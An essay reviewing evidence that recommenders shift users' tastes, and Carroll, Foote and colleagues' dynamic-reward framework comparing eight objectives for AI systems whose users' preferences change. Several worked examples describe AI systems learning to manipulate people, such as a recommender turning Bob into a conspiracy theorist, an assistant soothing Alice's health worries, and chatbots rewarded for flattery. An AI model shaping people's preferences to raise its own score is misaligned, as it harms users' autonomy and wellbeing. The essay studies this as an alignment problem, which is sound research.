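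Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, although this comparison, with about 3,760 participants, had a better chance of detecting one. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and 11.7% of those who switched to it followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People keep following these accounts after they turn the algorithm off, so they still see conservative posts. However, the people who switched the algorithm on and those who switched it off had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also differ in how easily a feed sways them.

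An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss influence the algorithm has already had. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram may have missed such influence when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no political effect.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people more partisan recommendations on a site that imitated YouTube and detected no polarising effect on their attitudes. The exposure was short, so this is weak evidence about what years of such recommendations would do.

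Experiments on what people watch or click face another difficulty, because behaviour can change while taste stays the same. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The experiment can show what people watch when a title is easier to find. To learn whether people came to like the category more, researchers would have to stop promoting it and see whether they kept choosing it.

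A lasting change in people's behaviour may come from a change in the recommender rather than in what they like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform increased engagement after it ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, which learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them. They distinguished this effect from persuasion using evidence that included changes in the mix of categories in people's feeds.

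People may also change the feedback they give on purpose. In an experiment described in CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, participants heard the same songs through nearly identical interfaces, but those who believed their actions would shape their later recommendations used likes and dislikes more. A service could mistake this for stronger feelings about the music.

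Simulated users can't settle whether a system's choices change what people like. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played film viewers who got only action and horror recommendations, and they began to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But the models may have been imitating what people have written about the effects of exposure.

A better test would be to promote one genre to randomly chosen listeners for a few weeks, then give everyone the same recommendations, chosen without using anything people did during the promotion. If the first group still chose more of that genre than the other listeners a month later, the recommender's learning couldn't explain the difference. Ratings of a fixed set of songs, collected outside the service, would help show whether the listeners' enjoyment had changed too.

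## Which preferences should count when they change

Even if a service could measure exactly how much it had changed someone's taste, it would still have to decide whether to serve the old taste or the new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food, so whatever the assistant does, it goes against something she asked for.

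Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though that prospect might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### A model in which the person changes too

The usual model for decisions made in steps is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the action and the current state of the world determine the odds of each possible next state, and a fixed reward function gives the step a number. Carroll, Foote and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a second state, θ, for everything in the person's mind that affects how they evaluate what the system does. This includes their beliefs and moods as well as their preferences.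 The model then needs two rules:

P(next world state, next θ | world state, θ, action)

reward = R_θ(world state, action, next world state)

The first rule lets the system's actions change the person. The second lets the same action get a different number under each θ. A person in one state can also evaluate what would happen to them in another. For example, most people would say now that they don't want to be deceived later, even if they would be happy at the time.

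In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. The rewards for each step are:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by how Bob feels at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob is still in his natural state when he sees it, and each later one scores +100. Over two steps, the system gets 0 for showing them and 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it gets 100 for showing them and 30 for doing nothing, so it does better by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

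No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob always wants to see it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

The paper has another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but energised Diana does, even at times when she would be tired. Many people would side with natural Bob and energised Diana, yet no formula that uses only the numbers can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical. A fuller description might separate them, for example by recording that Bob's new beliefs are false, but someone would still have to decide that false beliefs disqualify his new preferences.

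### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. In the table, r(θ, t) is how much a person in state θ values what happens at step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Idea | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of r(θ_t, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | It can pay to make people easier to please |
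| Final reward | Sum of r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | Sum of r(θ₀, t) | Ignoring later preferences removes the reason to change them | It locks in early preferences and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Sum of r(θ, t), averaged over the states the person would be in if the system did nothing | People should be free to change on their own | It gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still cause harmful influence |
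| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of r(θ_t, t), using only policies that leave the odds of every path of θ as they would be if the system did nothing | Without influence, real-time reward is safe | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | r(θ_t, t) for the current step | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | Sum of r(θ\*, t) for one chosen state θ\* | One state is the right judge | Someone has to choose it |
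| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | The system should do only what every state accepts | One objecting state can block everything |

Two more examples show how the objectives differ. In the first, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and value each step he remains one at −10. In the second, a service can show a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait is more rewarding at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the service and lowers later rewards.

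The paper works out the best policy under each objective. The clickbait results are for runs of one or two steps.

| Objective | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influences him, given three steps or more | Leaves him alone | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influences him | Pushes him to write until the last step, then stops | Shows news |
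| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Shows clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

With privileged reward, the designer chooses which state of the person's preferences is used to judge outcomes. If the designer chooses the starting state, the result matches the "initial" row. If the designer chooses Bob's preferences as they would be after the system influenced him, the system influences him.

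Derek's case shows that a system can have a reason to change people even if it scores everything by their initial preferences. Derek starts out ambitious and wants to be a poet, but the only way to make him one is to turn him into someone who hates it. Scoring by his final preferences gives an even stranger result. The system keeps him writing until the last step, then lets him stop so that he becomes ambitious again and approves of all the poetry he wrote. Scoring by initial preferences also works only as well as those preferences are good. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he somehow recovers, it will influence him again.

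Real-time reward can even lead the system to do something that the person opposes in every state. In another of the paper's examples, a person in the first state gives doing nothing a reward of 5 and influence a reward of 0. In the second state, they give doing nothing 25 and influence 20, so they prefer doing nothing in both states. But influence moves them to the second state, where both rewards are higher. Over three steps, the system can get 45 by influencing them twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for leaving them alone.

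Whether that is a mistake depends on what the ratings measure. If people in the second state really enjoy everything more, the influence might benefit them. If they only give higher ratings, the system has raised its score without improving anything. Real-time reward treats a 20 from one state as equal to a 20 from another, and a learner can't check this assumption from the ratings alone.

If natural Bob corrected his number to −10,000 to show how much he minds conspiracy theories, influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

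Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid bad outcomes in all three examples, and they do so by making the system do nothing. (In the clickbait example, the paper counts showing news as doing nothing.) But ParetoUD does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would consider staying undecided the worst outcome whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher. ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage either career but provides no basis for choosing between them, so the designer has to break the tie.

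ParetoUD also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues admit that their choice of news as the default is somewhat arbitrary. If the service had always shown clickbait, ParetoUD would block a switch to news, because a reader who isn't yet disillusioned rates clickbait above news.

### How far ahead the system looks

Some researchers have argued that systems should plan only one step ahead, because they would then have no incentive to influence what happens later. Others have argued for longer planning horizons, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that either view can be right.

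A longer horizon gives a system time to influence someone in ways that take many steps, such as gradually teaching them a difficult idea or getting them addicted. It also gives the system time to make up for the reward it loses by influencing them, as it does with Bob after three steps. The paper proves a general version of this for real-time reward, in a simplified setting where the person has two possible states, can't return from the second, and nothing is random. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the person changes than it ever could without the change, it will influence the person once its horizon is long enough.

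But a longer horizon can also remove a reason to influence people, because it includes drawbacks that appear later. A service that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, but if it always looks at least two steps ahead, it sticks to news because it takes the reader's disillusionment into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Both effects can occur in one case. Suppose doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence earns a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence people, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove that incentive. A real service offers many ways to influence people, each with its own range, so a horizon that removes the incentive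 for clickbait might be just long enough to create one for habit-forming tricks.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might choose videos one at a time, but base each choice on its predicted effect on the person's total watch time for the session. If the company keeps retraining the prediction model on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender's choices approach those of a system that plans the whole session.

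### What existing systems resemble

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period come closest to real-time reward, since people click according to their preferences at the time. Most deployed recommenders optimise only the next response, which is closer to myopic reward.

Developers use something like initial reward when they learn a reward model from someone's present preferences and then train a chatbot to maximise it over long conversations. The paper describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained this way for Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

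Ordinary training of chatbots on human comparisons fits the myopic objective if a step is one whole answer. If a step is a single word, the training resembles the final-reward objective, because the labeller judges the answer after reading all of it. The labeller may then prefer an answer because it changed their mind as they read, for example through flattery or an air of authority.

These comparisons show what each kind of training would reward under certain assumptions, such as that the system's records reveal the person's state and that everyone changes according to the same rules. Real systems only partly meet these assumptions. The comparisons don't show that any particular recommender or chatbot has learned to influence people.

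### Whether to serve someone a food they have never tried

The paper's examples mostly involve influence that someone might object to, but the same objectives can also rule out trying new things, which is usually harmless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assistant is planning ten dinners for someone who has never eaten natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans, and expects to dislike it. Before tasting it, they value each meal of natto at −1, compared with 0 for their usual dinner. After tasting it once, they will value each meal at +5.

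- Under initial reward, ten natto dinners score −10, so the assistant never serves it.
- Under final reward, they score +50. Even the first dinner counts as +5, although the person was dreading it.
- Under real-time reward, they score −1 + 9 × 5 = 44, so the assistant serves natto.
- Under myopic reward, the assistant compares −1 with 0 at every dinner and never serves it.
- Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant can't serve it, because tasting it would change the person's state.
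- Under ParetoUD, the person who hasn't tasted it objects, and that is enough to block it.

The natural shifts reward objective also rules out natto if the person would never have tried it on their own. The privileged reward objective gives whichever answer the designer chose in advance. So most of the cautious objectives would keep this person from trying a food they would love.

Initial reward doesn't even reliably make the assistant cautious. If the person expected to value natto at +1 but would value it at −5 after tasting it, the assistant would serve it at all ten dinners and give itself a score of +10, like Derek's assistant.

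The trouble comes from treating −1 and +5 as two reward functions that disagree. One can instead say that the person has had one fixed reward for natto all along and didn't know what it was. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that natto is worth +5 to them and an 80% chance that it is worth −2.5. That averages −1, as before. But, as with the untried fruit in the earlier example, they can stop after one bad try, so the expected total is

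−1 + 9 × 0.2 × 5 = 8

The person would now agree to the trial before tasting anything. The earlier and later selves no longer disagree about what natto is worth, because the earlier self was only guessing. In the assistive bandit, the person is also learning about fixed rewards, so the robot can make them try a new arm without raising the question of which self's preferences count.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues would probably accept this description of the natto. They think that a change in beliefs, or the loss of appetite after breakfast, should generally not count as a change in the reward function. But they point out that reward-learning methods can't yet reliably distinguish beliefs and appetite from preferences. A designer who models beliefs separately still has to stop the system from gaining by deceiving people, perhaps by scoring everything as the person would if their beliefs were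 correct.

It is fair to call a change in preference "learning" if the person's earlier view was a guess about the same thing they later experienced, and what they learned doesn't depend on who arranged the experience. A change of mind about natto after trying it seems to meet both conditions. Most people who say they won't like natto will admit they are guessing, and they would probably form the same opinion of it in a restaurant as at home with an assistant.

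Cigarettes are different because smoking creates much of the desire it satisfies. A non-smoker might value a cigarette at −1 and a smoker at +5, but the smoker's +5 is largely relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes created, and the non-smoker's −1 was not a mistake. Influenced Bob might also say that he has learned the truth about the world, but he is wrong if the theories are false. Acquired tastes such as black coffee fall in between. People may be discovering a pleasure that was always available to them, or repetition may have created it, and the experiments on exposure described earlier don't settle which.

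A system shouldn't decide case by case whether a changed preference counts as a discovery, because it could give that label to every change that raised its score. Its designers could limit the damage from a wrong label by allowing only trials that risk little and are easy to undo. One dinner of natto meets that condition, but a first cigarette may not.

### Choosing on behalf of other selves

Philosophers considered this question long before recommender systems existed. Derek's example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which examines several theories of what it is rational for a person to do. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to those they will have later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* likens this theory to initial reward, and both have the same weakness, since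 under either one Derek should commit himself to a life he will hate.

According to the self-interest theory, people should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if they don't want to now. That would spare Derek, but the theory doesn't define "best" for someone whose values change. The obvious definition is the sum of how well each moment goes, which leads back to real-time reward and Bob. The philosopher James Griffin rejected this "totting-up" of well-being, and others have argued that a life's narrative also matters, so two lives with the same total might not be equally good.

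Parfit also considered judging a life as a whole, from no particular point in time. He rejected this as a practical possibility because people make every judgment at some moment in their lives. An assistant can record what Alice wanted in every year she used it, but each entry is still her view at one moment, and the assistant has to decide how to combine those views.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as whether to become a parent. People can't know beforehand what having a child will be like for them, and having one may also change what they care about. Paul argues that they therefore can't decide rationally in the usual way, by comparing how much they value each outcome. Edna Ullmann-Margalit made a related argument about big decisions in 2006. If a decision replaces the values a person would use to judge it, neither the old values nor the new ones provide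 a neutral basis for making it.

An obvious objection is that people have some evidence about their future values. They can ask parents who used to be like them, and treat those values as one more uncertainty, as in the natto example. Paul replies that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about other people for one of the most personal choices of their life. This worry is serious for parenthood but hardly applies to choosing dinner. It becomes more pressing when an assistant makes the prediction, because an assistant with data on millions of parents might predict a person's future values better than the person can, which would leave them even less part in the decision.

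Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, examines three ways to avoid the problem before proposing his own. One is to say that a person's values never really change, because a single deeper set of values explains all the apparent changes. The natto example used a version of this. Another is to rely on people's preferences about which preferences to have, and the third is to suppose that there is one correct set of values. Pettigrew rejects all three and argues for a weighted average:

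value of an outcome = sum over past, present and future selves of (weight of that self × how much that self values the outcome)

*choosing for changing selves i*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, argues that a person's past and future selves should get some weight in present decisions. The present self decides for all of them and will soon hand that power to a later self. Its decisions affect future selves, so it owes them some consideration. It may also owe something to past selves, who made sacrifices to put it where it is.

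A simple version with two selves, where the present self has weight w and the future self has weight 1 − w, gives sensible answers to the earlier examples. Serving natto is worth −w + 5(1 − w) per meal, which is above 0 if w is below about 83%. Continuing to show Bob conspiracy theories is worth −100w + 100(1 − w) per step, while leaving him in his natural state is worth 10 per step, so influencing him is better only if w is below 45%. With equal weights, the assistant would serve the natto and leave Bob alone.

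But equal weights would favour influencing Bob if influenced Bob valued each conspiracy theory at more than 120. A system that used equal weights could therefore justify almost any change by making the changed person enthusiastic enough about it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues raise two further objections. If people choose new weights at every decision, they may keep abandoning their own plans. It also isn't clear that weights and values are separate. Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist. If so, giving that future self a low weight counts the same attitude twice. Pettigrew's book was a reply to Paul, who wasn't convinced.

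Paul and Pettigrew also disagree about when an outsider may influence someone, a question closer to an assistant's position. In 2019, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgment afterwards. By that standard, the natto is legitimate, but so is Bob's conversion. In 2022, Pettigrew proposed that the person should judge the nudge to be good both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this test from a single nudge to a whole policy. In Pettigrew's test, however, the person's judgment before the nudge already gives some weight to their other selves. Someone who expects to dislike natto could therefore approve of trying it for the sake of the person they might become, whereas under ParetoUD their dislike alone would block it.

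### Replies to the eight objectives

In more recent work, researchers mostly accept that no formula will settle the matter and look for reasons to trust some changes more than others. Keswani and colleagues argue that it depends on why a person's moral judgments changed. If the later judgments reflect better-formed preferences, an AI system should follow them. If the person has simply stopped considering all the available information, it may be right to keep following the earlier ones. This test is useful for judgments about who should get a kidney, because people can deliberate about them. It would help less with a preference about natto, because people can't learn how it tastes by deliberating.

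*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one person to a population, whose values can change as generations replace each other or when conditions suddenly shift. An objective that locks in early preferences could do more harm to a population than to one person. Bob can at least turn off an assistant that holds him to his old views, but people born later would have had no say in the preferences that their society's systems preserve.

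Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond most directly. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that ruling out influence is the wrong goal because any system people use for long will shape what they want. They slightly overstate the first objection by saying that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always meets the requirement to be no worse than inaction, but in Taylor's case both careers are better for all of Taylor's possible selves, so ParetoUD rules inaction out. Their main point still holds wherever one of the person's possible selves objects.

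Their alternative divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The model also tracks the person's beliefs, and it separates what the system does from how its designers have arranged the interaction, such as the way it frames options. The system then tries to improve the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change them. One limit covers conflict between the layers:

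sum over steps of γ^t × (disagreement between the layers at step t) ≤ a set tolerance

γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later conflict less weight. Another limit, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person can be with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end.

Bob's case shows that endorsement isn't enough by itself, because he endorses everything once he has been influenced. Endorsement has the same flaw as final reward. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want influence to be "epistemically grounded", or based on good information, and bounded against manipulation. They describe their formal model as a sketch and haven't tested it, and someone would still have to choose the tolerances.

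Alice's case shows a problem with the limit on inner conflict. She wants fast food now but also wants to be healthy in the long run, so her layers of preference conflict. An assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her eat better or by persuading her to stop caring about her health. Either would satisfy the limit, and Alice might eventually endorse either. A rule against false beliefs would stop the assistant from telling her that fast food is harmless, but it might still allow the assistant to stop mentioning her health.
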